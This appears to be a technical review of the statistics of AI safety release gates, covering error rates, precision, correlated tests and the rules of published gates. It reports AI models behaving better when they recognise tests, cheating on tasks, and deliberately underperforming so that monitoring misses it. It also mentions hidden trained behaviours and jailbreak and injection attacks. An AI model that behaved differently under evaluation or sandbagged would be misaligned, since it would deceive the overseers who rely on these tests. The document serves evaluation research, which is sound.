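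The direction can differ between models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose improved the results and an incorrect one worsened them. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

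If a model failed a fifth as often in tests as in use, a test could put its failure rate below 1% even though the rate in use was almost 5%. Testers could compensate by lowering the limit to 0.2%, which would require 1,497 items per evaluation, but they would need to know the ratio, which the test cannot measure. A model's recognition of tests can also bias all five evaluations at once, as a shared judge can. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

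## What a combined pass says about the model

If a gate has a false-pass rate of 5%, it passes at most 5% of unsafe models. The share of passing models that are safe, called the gate's precision, also depends on how often the gate passes safe models and how common safe models are among the candidates, so it may not be 95%.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a gate tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are acceptable. With 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate, it passes 80 of the acceptable models and 45 of the 900 unacceptable ones. Only 80 of the 125 passing models, or 64%, are acceptable.

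This is an application of Bayes' rule. If b is the share of candidates that are acceptable, σ the chance that an acceptable candidate passes and q the chance that an unacceptable one does,

precision = bσ / [bσ + (1 − b)q].

Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by σ/q. In the example σ/q is 16, so the odds go from 1:9 to 16:9.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same numbers to candidate drugs and finds that if a tenth of them work, 36% of the significant results are false. Low power makes this worse, and *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* calculates that at 30% power, 60% of the positive results are false.

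The next table shows the rule applied to two suites from the running example. Acceptable models have a failure rate of 0.1% on each of the five evaluations. Unacceptable models have a failure rate of 1%, the limit, on one evaluation and never fail on the others, so about 5% of them pass each suite.

| Share of candidates that are acceptable | Precision with 299 items each, no failures allowed (22% power) | Precision with 628 items each, two failures allowed (88% power) |
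|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 33% | 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The two suites control the false-pass rate equally well, but when one candidate in ten is acceptable, a pass on the longer suite is about twice as likely to be correct. Extra power therefore helps the people who rely on the gate as well as the developers of good models.

These figures assume that the unacceptable candidates are the kind hardest to catch. If they instead have a 3% failure rate on one evaluation, only about 1 in 9,000 passes the shorter suite. When a tenth of candidates are acceptable, this raises the suite's precision from 33% to 99.6%. To calculate precision, a developer therefore needs to know the failure rates of the unacceptable candidates as well as their share of all candidates.

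Kaur applies the same reasoning to attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack makes 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable models fail, withstanding it doesn't change the probability that a model is safe. If the attack still makes 90% of unsafe models fail but only 85% of acceptable ones, withstanding five independent attempts divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.6. Withstanding a single attempt divides those odds by 9 if the attack makes only 10% of acceptable models fail. Reports of attack success usually give only one of the two failure rates.

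#### Where the base rate comes from

Colquhoun's 36% depends on the assumption that 10% of the drugs work. If half work, only 6% of the significant results are false. A published reply, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objects that the 10% is a guess but doesn't dispute the arithmetic. It points out that the false share falls to 5% once about 55% of the hypotheses are true.

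AI developers have the same difficulty, because nobody knows what share of candidate models is acceptable. They can use a range instead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a conservative form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor considers every prior belief in a permitted set and uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support. If a developer is sure only that between 5% and 20% of candidates are acceptable, a gate with σ/q of 16 has a precision between 46% and 80%, and the conservative figure is 46%.

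#### Raising precision with longer evaluations

A developer can raise precision by making q smaller. In the running example, each evaluation could have 1,480 items and allow four failures. A model at the limit then passes at most 0.1% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate on all five evaluations passes the gate 91% of the time. If one candidate in ten is acceptable, precision is 99%. This suite needs 7,400 items, while the suite with 66% precision needs 3,140.

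Adding items works only if the grader makes no errors. If there is a 1% chance that the grader cannot recognise the kind of failure a model produces, q cannot fall below about 1%, and precision cannot exceed 92% however many items the developer adds. The developer would then need a different test for the same flaw, preferably one that does not miss the same kind of failure.

### Pollanen's model of overlapping tests

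Pollanen calculates how much extra tests help when they tend to miss the same flawed models. In this setup, a training run produces many candidate models, and each one either meets a single deployment criterion or does not. Each test is a whole benchmark with a pass or fail verdict, which is an imperfect indicator of whether the model meets the criterion.

The model has four inputs:

- the miss rate, m, which is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test
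- the false-alarm rate, η, which is the chance that an acceptable candidate fails a given test
- the imbalance, Ω, which is the number of unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one
- the latent correlation, ρ, which describes how far the tests err together

Pollanen's main calculations use m = 30%, η = 5% and Ω = 100. These are illustrative values, not measurements of real benchmarks.

#### The shared factor

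Each candidate has a hidden value θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an unacceptable candidate, θ measures how well its flaw hides from the tests. For an acceptable one, it measures how clearly the tests recognise its quality. On test j the candidate gets the hidden score

Sⱼ = √ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · εⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh random noise, also standard normal. The candidate passes if Sⱼ exceeds a threshold c. The threshold is 0.52 for unacceptable candidates, so that 30% of them pass each test, and −1.64 for acceptable ones, so that 95% pass.

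For a candidate with a known θ, the tests are independent, and the chance of passing any one of them is

π(θ) = Φ((√ρ · θ − c) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The number of passes is then binomial. To get the chance that a random candidate of one class passes an r-of-k gate, Pollanen averages over θ:

G = ∫ P(Bin(k, π(θ)) ≥ r) φ(θ) dθ,

where φ is the normal density. Applied to acceptable candidates, the integral gives σ, and applied to unacceptable ones, it gives q.

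The average covers flawed candidates with very different chances of passing. At a latent correlation of 0.3, a flawed candidate with θ = 0 passes each test 27% of the time and has practically no chance of passing 20 in a row. One with θ = 3 passes each test 91% of the time and has a 15% chance of passing all 20. Only about 1 flawed candidate in 740 has a θ that high, but such candidates make up much of what passes a strict pass-all rule.

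#### Why a stricter gate raises precision

Pollanen proves four results for the case where m is less than 1 − η and both classes have the same latent correlation, below 1. For a fixed set of tests, precision rises with the number of passes required. Under a pass-all rule, precision rises and approaches 100% as tests are added, but the share of good candidates that pass approaches zero.

If the tests are independent, each test added under a pass-all rule multiplies σ/q by (1 − η)/m, which is 3.17 here, so the ratio grows without limit as tests are added. At the same time, σ = 0.95ᵏ shrinks towards zero.

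For correlated tests, let U be a candidate's chance of passing a single test, given its θ. Let L(u) be the density of U at u among acceptable candidates divided by its density among unacceptable ones. L(u) increases with u, so high values of U are relatively more common among acceptable candidates. The proof has three steps.

1. The probability of exactly j passes among acceptable candidates, divided by the same probability among unacceptable ones, is a weighted average of L(u). The weight is proportional to uʲ(1 − u)ᵏ⁻ʲ times the density for unacceptable candidates.
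2. Going from j passes to j + 1 multiplies the weight by u/(1 − u). This shifts it towards higher values of u, where L(u) is larger, so the average rises. Each additional pass is therefore better evidence that the candidate is acceptable.
3. Raising r by one removes the lowest passing count, which has the weakest evidence, so σ/q rises and precision rises with it.

A similar argument applies to longer pass-all suites, because each added test multiplies the weight by u. As k grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1, where L(u) grows without bound, so precision approaches 100%. But every candidate's U is below 1, so its chance of passing all k tests, Uᵏ, approaches zero.

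Pollanen notes that without the assumption of equal correlations, precision need not rise with the number of passes required. Suppose the tests are independent for acceptable candidates but have a latent correlation of 0.3 for unacceptable ones, as might happen if every test misses the same few flaws. With Pollanen's other values, a pass-all gate has a precision of 79% with 20 tests and 88% with 74, but only about 15% with 200. At 200 tests, almost every acceptable candidate fails at least one, and most of those that pass are unacceptable ones whose flaws the tests miss.

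#### The number of tests needed

To reach a precision target τ, q/σ must be at most (1 − τ)/(τΩ). For 99% precision with 100 bad candidates for every good one (Ω = 100), the limit is about 1 in 9,900. The table gives the smallest pass-all suite that meets each target.

| Latent correlation | Tests for 90% precision | Good candidates kept | Tests for 99% precision | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
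| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

In the first row, the eight tests are independent, so q is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, and σ is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The number of tests needed also depends heavily on the other inputs. With independent tests, six would be enough for 99% precision if one candidate in ten were acceptable, and four would be enough if the miss rate were 5% instead of 30%.

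Pollanen recommends requiring the smallest number of passes, r, that meets the precision target, because any stricter rule rejects more good candidates. With 20 independent tests, r is only 15, and the rule accepts nearly every good candidate. At a latent correlation of 0.1, r rises to 19, and the rule accepts 74% of good candidates. At 0.3, even a pass-all rule on 20 tests reaches only 86% precision, which is below the target. With 80 tests at that correlation, the pass-all rule meets the target but accepts only 28% of good candidates. If no rule meets the target, Pollanen's method reports that instead of defaulting to pass-all.

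#### Why correlation helps power but hurts precision

Under a pass-all rule, correlation between tests makes good candidates more likely to pass, just as correlation between endpoints raises the power of a clinical trial. With 20 tests, raising the latent correlation from 0 to 0.3 increases the share of good candidates kept from 36% to 56%.

Correlation between test items raises the chance of passing far more for bad candidates than for good ones. A bad candidate's chance of passing all 20 tests rises from about 1 in 30 billion to about 1 in 1,000. The ratio σ/q falls from 10 billion to about 590, and precision falls from almost 100% to 86%.

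A trial's sample-size calculation does not show how correlated errors weaken a pass-all rule, because the significance level of each test already limits the chance of a false success. In Berger's worst case, the model breaches a single limit and only one test can catch the breach, whatever the correlation. In Pollanen's model, every test can catch the same flaw, so a flawed model passes only if all of them miss it. The chance of that is small, but it rises when the tests err together.

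Each further test therefore stops a smaller share of the remaining flawed candidates than the one before. An independent test would stop 70% of the flawed candidates that had passed every earlier test. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the second test stops 57% of the flawed candidates that passed the first. Between the 20th test and the 74th, each test stops on average only about 6% of the remaining flawed candidates and rejects about 1% of the remaining good ones.

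Dependence between tests does not always destroy information, as another of Pollanen's examples shows. Suppose acceptable models always get the same verdict on two tests, and unacceptable models always get opposite verdicts. Each test alone could be useless, but the pair would separate the two classes perfectly. The numbers in the table hold only for tests linked by a single shared factor.

#### A release decision with 500 candidates

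In Pollanen's worked example, a training run produces 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and about 2% of them, or ten, meet the criterion. The team has 12 tests with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, assumes a latent correlation of 0.2 and wants 99% precision. The table also shows the results if the true correlation is 0.4. The rows for zero correlation follow from the same formulas.

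| Latent correlation | Passes required | Good candidates kept | Precision | Expected number of bad candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 12 | 88% | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 12 of 12 | 54% | over 99.9% | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 11 of 12 | 86% | 79% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 12 of 12 | 62% | 94% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 11 of 12 | 86% | 40% | 12.8 |
| 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 69% | 62% | 4.3 |

At the assumed correlation, no rule reaches 99% precision. A team that still uses the pass-all rule accepts a lower standard, and Pollanen argues that it should do so explicitly. If the true correlation is 0.4, more than a third of the checkpoints that pass under this rule are bad. A team that assumed the tests were independent would have chosen the 11-of-12 rule and expected 99.9% precision, but at a correlation of 0.4 it would get only 40%.

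Adding tests would not be a reliable fix either, unless the team first measures the correlation, because the number of tests needed depends on it. To reach 99% precision, a pass-all suite needs 22 tests if the correlation is 0.2 and 216 if it is 0.4.

Precision here is the probability that a checkpoint the team picks at random before testing is acceptable, given that it passes. This figure no longer applies if the team releases the passing checkpoint that scores best on another measure, such as capability, because that checkpoint could be more likely to be unacceptable than a random passing one.

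#### Checking a gate on labelled models

With Pollanen's procedure, a team can avoid assuming a latent factor by measuring the gate directly on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable.

1. Fix the tests, their pass marks and a shortlist of J possible rules, such as 18-of-20 and 19-of-20.
2. Run the tests on independent samples of acceptable and unacceptable models that represent the candidates the gate will face.
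3. For each rule, calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound U on q and a lower bound L on σ. Each bound has an error probability of δ/(2J), so all 2J of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Calculate the guaranteed precision, L/(L + ΩU), and choose the most lenient rule for which it meets the target.

Dividing by 2J is a Bonferroni correction, which lets the team choose among the rules after seeing the results. The value of Ω has to come from another source, because the team decides how many models of each class to include.

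Showing that a rule has high precision requires a very large amount of data. For 99% precision with Ω = 100, a shortlist of 20 rules and 95% confidence, the team needs about 221,000 unacceptable models, none of which may pass, if it has already shown that the gate keeps at least 30% of acceptable ones. If the gate keeps only 9.7%, the team needs about 682,000. Fixing a single rule in advance reduces the first figure only to about 122,000. A target of 90% precision is more practical. If one candidate in ten is acceptable, it requires about 1,000 unacceptable models for a single rule.

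Existing collections are much smaller. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. If a gate stopped all 56, and they were independent draws from the bad models it would face, a developer could be 95% confident only that the gate's false-pass rate is below 5.2%. But the models are not independent, because they are variants of one base model with only 14 different flaws. If each behaviour is counted once, the bound is 19%.

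The result also depends on how the bad models were trained. With the most effective tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs overall, but in 87% of runs on one group of models. That group had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. A miss rate measured on that group alone would be far too low for the others. Similarly, checkpoints from one training run resemble each other too closely to count as separate observations.

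#### Requirements that a model must meet

Pollanen warns against using an r-of-k rule to waive individually mandatory requirements, which belong in separate pass-all checks. The five evaluations in the running example are individually mandatory because each has its own limit.

A developer can use both rules at different levels. For weapons help, the model might have to pass a set number of tests that use different graders and methods of attack. Each of the other four limits would have a similar group of tests, and the model would pass the gate only if it passed all five groups. By Berger's argument, the chance of a false pass is then no higher than that of the weakest group. If each group passes 95% of good models, the gate passes at least 75% of them.

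The tests in a group must all measure the same limit. For example, direct requests and requests presented as fiction belong in separate groups if the model must handle both safely.

### Correlation across models

Few developers have thousands of labelled bad models, but anyone can look up the scores of many models on public benchmarks. Several studies in 2026 measured how similarly safety benchmarks rank models. This correlation across models is a different quantity from Pollanen's ρ and not a substitute for it.

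#### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then compared the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores.

The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. AHB, another test of harmful requests, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

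A single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors, so there may not be exactly three, but the result is strong evidence against treating "safety" as one quantity that all eight benchmarks measure.

#### Benchmarks for AI agents

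Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether one agent-safety benchmark could replace another for ranking models. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models, and three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

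| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 0.30 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 |

On each benchmark, random halves of the items ranked the models almost identically, so having too few items does not explain the disagreement. Having too few models is a more serious problem. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 for the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it vanished with 18 models. In a quarter of random groups of seven, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

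Wang and colleagues also measured each model's general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under attack. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and some agreement was expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

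A model can look safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the model with the best AgentHarm score, Llama-3.1-8B, had one of the lowest knowledge scores. More capable models are not necessarily safer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that across eight agents that operate phones, general capability correlated at only 0.24 with a safety score called Cond-Safe.

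An earlier comparison found even less agreement. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.10, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm but the safest on AgentDojo, a test of resistance to hidden instructions. However, ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on one benchmark, so its ranking could hardly match any of the others.

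#### Shared format

Similar scores can also reflect similar test design. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in their main analysis. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. A shared answer format and type of scoring predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared subject did. When Desai and colleagues classified test design only by whether an LLM judge scored the benchmark, a shared subject no longer predicted a higher correlation.

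*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that the rankings of 26 small language models varied substantially between AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench.

#### Why this is not Pollanen's correlation

Pollanen's ρ applies within a class. It describes whether an unacceptable model that escapes one test is more likely than other unacceptable models to escape the next. The benchmark studies mix good and bad models and have no independent label to separate them.

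Pooling acceptable and unacceptable models can make two tests' verdicts correlate even when the tests are independent within each class (ρ = 0). Suppose each test has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If half the models are acceptable, the correlation between the verdicts across all models is 0.45, because acceptable models tend to pass both tests. If 2% are acceptable, it is 0.04. A developer who used 0.45 as ρ would build a suite of hundreds or thousands of tests when eight would be enough.

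A low correlation between two benchmarks across models does not show that two tests of the same flaw would miss different cases. The benchmarks may measure different things, in which case they are not two indicators of one criterion and Pollanen's model does not apply to them.

Adjusting for general knowledge, as Wang and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, since two models with the same MMLU score can differ in whether they meet a safety limit. The scale also differs, because Pollanen's ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and the correlation between pass and fail verdicts is lower. If half the models in a class pass each test, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between verdicts. To estimate ρ, a developer needs models already classified as acceptable or unacceptable by an independent standard.

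Correlation across models does affect precision in another way, because it helps determine how many candidates meet all the limits. Suppose abilities are normally distributed and half of all models meet the limit on each of two benchmarks. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 25% of models meet both limits. With the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, 42% do. With a correlation of −0.77, the lower end of the range for OR-Bench-Hard, 11% do. For a gate with 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate, precision would be 92% at the correlation of 0.89 and 66% at −0.77.

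## The rules and item counts of published gates

OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release its most capable models by weighing test results alongside other evidence. Two software gates published in 2026 use fixed thresholds instead. One has too few safety tests to support its limit, and the other lets a new version through unless the evidence against it is fairly strong.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was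 revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI may deploy a model if, in every category, either the model is below High or its safeguards reduce the risk enough. This is a pass-any rule inside a pass-all rule. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

The second option now matters most. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings of its two newest models.

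| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | below High |

The case for releasing Sol therefore relies on low capability in only one category, and the case for releasing Astra does not rely on it in any category. The 2025 framework requires only security controls for self-improvement at the High level.

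The second option adds a chance of a false pass, as it does under any pass-any rule, even if OpenAI examines the safeguards only after finding a dangerous capability.

#### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's burden of proof differs between capability evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI sets thresholds for its automated capability evaluations in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. This standard is close to proof of hazard. For safeguards, the committee recommends deployment only if it is confident that they are sufficient, which is proof of safety without a stated confidence level.

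OpenAI has sometimes required proof of safety in capability evaluations too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and EU law, reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Neither document says how many evaluations a model may fail. OpenAI's decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. The company's leadership can accept or reject the committee's recommendation.

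OpenAI runs the capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and tools available, because a capable model that refused to answer could look harmless. This precaution does not help if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Like a shared judge, deliberate underperformance could bias every capability evaluation at once.

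### Alarms that lead to further tests

If an automated evaluation suggests that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's committee can accept that finding or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

A deep dive prevents false alarms from stopping good models, but it also gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If the automated evaluations miss 5% of dangerous models and deep dives wrongly clear 10% of the dangerous models that are flagged, 14.5% of dangerous models pass in total. OpenAI could offset part of this increase by also ordering deep dives on some models that raised no alarm.

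A single threshold can have several triggers. OpenAI considers a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. A model stays below Critical only if it can do neither.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help with evading screening. An early version rarely refused these requests when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off. SecureBio, an outside tester, reported this, and in response OpenAI supplied an updated version before release that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

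Under a pass-any rule for the two layers of protection, the early version would have passed because the classifiers were working. OpenAI strengthened the other layer anyway, which helps if the classifiers later fail. How much the clean retest proves depends on the number of requests and whether they were new. Thirty new, independent requests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

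### What percentages without counts can show

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or websites rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Its resistance to users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions reached 99.99%. OpenAI does not give the number of queries behind these figures, so readers cannot calculate an exact bound.

If each figure is a simple share of queries, its decimals set a minimum number of queries. A figure of 99.79% requires at least 466 queries, and 99.99% requires at least 6,667. The possible bounds still vary widely.

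| Reported resistance | Possible result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.79% | 1 failure in 466 queries | 1.0% |
| 99.79% | 21 failures in 10,000 queries | 0.30% |
| 99.99% | 1 failure in 6,667 queries | 0.07% |
| 99.99% | 10 failures in 100,000 queries | 0.02% |

These bounds assume independent queries, but attacks from an automated attacker often resemble one another. OpenAI also used the same attack system, GPT-Red, for training and testing, so the low failure rates may not apply to other kinds of attack. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

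OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for those jailbreak results, so readers can estimate the number of prompts. For example, an interval from 96% to 98% would imply about 1,100 prompts.

The size of an improvement is also hard to interpret without counts. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If Astra received five flags and its predecessor ten, a difference at least that large in Astra's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the models were equally safe. With 50 and 100 flags, it would very rarely occur by chance.

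For requests that combine text and images, OpenAI writes that a decline in the "hate" category "is not statistically significant". This is a proof-of-hazard statement, so it is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a real decline.

OpenAI built some of the other tests in the card from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In another test, attackers get several attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that independently fails 1% of attempts would pass a 100-attempt test 37% of the time, so a success rate from this test means little without the number of attempts allowed.

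OpenAI itself cautions in the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A gate with five thresholds

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a pass-all gate for a marketing assistant built from several AI agents. Each run sends a bank of test questions to a new version of the assistant and measures five things:

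- at least 80% of tests must succeed
- the assistant must keep track of earlier research in at least 90% of the relevant tests
- the 95th percentile of response times must be under 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests must pass
- at least 80% of answers that require outside information must cite evidence

The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds. It rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and holds any other version for human review. A version could therefore fail a third of its safety tests and go to review instead of being rejected.

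Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 of 38 runs. It rejected the first two because only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. Removing the safety threshold would not have changed any of the 38 decisions.

The gate compares observed rates with its limits and does not test for statistical significance. Maiorano gives the total number of tests in each run but not the number of safety tests. If there were 50, the gate would allow two failures. A version with a true safety failure rate of 5%, the limit, would then pass the safety threshold 54% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass 11% of the time.

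#### The evidence from one run

The last run had 133 tests and passed every threshold. The table shows what each result establishes, if the tests are independent and the scoring is correct.

| Measure | Failure limit | Result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20% | 2 failures in 133 | 4.7% |
| Response over 15 seconds | 5% | 95th percentile of 13.8 seconds | between 2.2% and 9.7% |
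| Safety | 5% | 97% passed | at least 6% |
| Keeping track of research | 10% | 100% passed | unknown |
| Citing evidence | 20% | 100% passed | unknown |

Only the task success result clearly shows that the failure rate is below its limit. The response time result is a range because anywhere from zero to seven of the 133 responses could have taken longer than 15 seconds.

The number of safety tests is unknown, but the safety result cannot establish that the true failure rate is below the 5% limit. At a pass rate of 97%, the upper bound on the true failure rate stays above 6% for any number of tests up to 133. With an observed failure rate of 3%, it would take about 336 tests, with ten failures, to bring that bound below 5%.

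For the last two measures, a perfect score would be enough with 29 research tests and 14 citation tests. The run may have had that many, but the published figures don't show whether it did. In two other runs, 86% of the relevant answers cited evidence, which could mean six out of seven.

None of the 38 runs could have shown a safety failure rate below 5%, so the gate would have promoted none of them under a proof-of-safety rule at the 5% level. The runs with perfect safety scores had only 13 tests in total, and all the others had too many failures for their size. The combined pass is therefore evidence that the assistant usually completes its tasks, but not that it meets all five limits.

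#### Whether the promoted versions were good

Maiorano reports that the full gate promoted no severe failures. But there was no independent measure of which versions were good, so nobody can calculate the gate's false-pass rate from the 38 runs.

In a separate check of 60 individual answers, an LLM judge rejected nine of the 40 that the gate had accepted, for problems such as invented product features and answers that broke off early. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 that the gate had rejected, mostly for slow responses, which a judge cannot see in the text. Two human evaluators agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of the answers. The gate's automatic checks and a reader's opinion measure different things, so the observed pass rate depends on which is used.

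The article's pseudocode also needs correcting before anyone copies the gate. It treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so it would reject any version whose 95th-percentile response time was under 10.5 seconds. The logged decisions do not follow the pseudocode.

### A gate that compares two versions

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. An IT consulting firm uses it to decide whether clients should adopt a new version. The test sets have tens to a few hundred cases.

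The first of AGO's two parts examines each case and can promote it, send it to human review, block it or mark it as not evaluable. Missing evidence can never lead to promotion, so the burden of proof is on the new version. The whole run is promoted only if every case is, which is a strict rule for large test sets. If a good system has a 1% chance of a problem in each case, a run of 200 cases avoids review only 13% of the time.

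The second part compares the new version with the old one. Let p_A be the old version's pass rate and p_B the new version's. AGO starts from a uniform prior for the pass rate in each group of cases, updates it with the results and calculates

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data),

the probability that the new version is worse by more than a tolerated margin δ, normally three percentage points. It blocks the version if ρ is at least 0.8. The default profile sends it to review if ρ is at least 0.5, and a stricter profile does so at 0.4. Below that, this part of the gate promotes the version.

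Zeloni and colleagues simulated the comparison 1,000 times for each of several sample sizes. The old version passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the group. The new version's pass rates were five points lower, the same or five points higher. For comparison, a simple rule promoted the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's. The table gives the percentage of new versions promoted, with AGO in its stricter profile.

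| Cases per version | Worse, simple rule | Worse, AGO | Unchanged, AGO | Better, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 52.7% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

AGO promotes fewer of the worse versions at every sample size, but it still promotes 22.2% to 35.1% of them. The default profile promotes 29.8% to 43.9%, no better than the simple rule.

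The reason is the threshold for ρ. The estimated difference between the versions is roughly symmetric around the observed difference, so a threshold of 0.5 is almost equivalent to the simple rule of checking whether the observed decline is larger than three points. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises what the new version must achieve by only about a quarter of a standard error.

Requiring ρ to be below 0.05 would be much closer to proof of safety. By a normal approximation, with 200 cases per version, the gate would then promote only about 1.5% of the worse versions, but also only about 22% of unchanged ones and 83% of better ones. To promote 80% of unchanged versions under this rule, AGO would need about 1,600 cases per version, far more than its users normally have.

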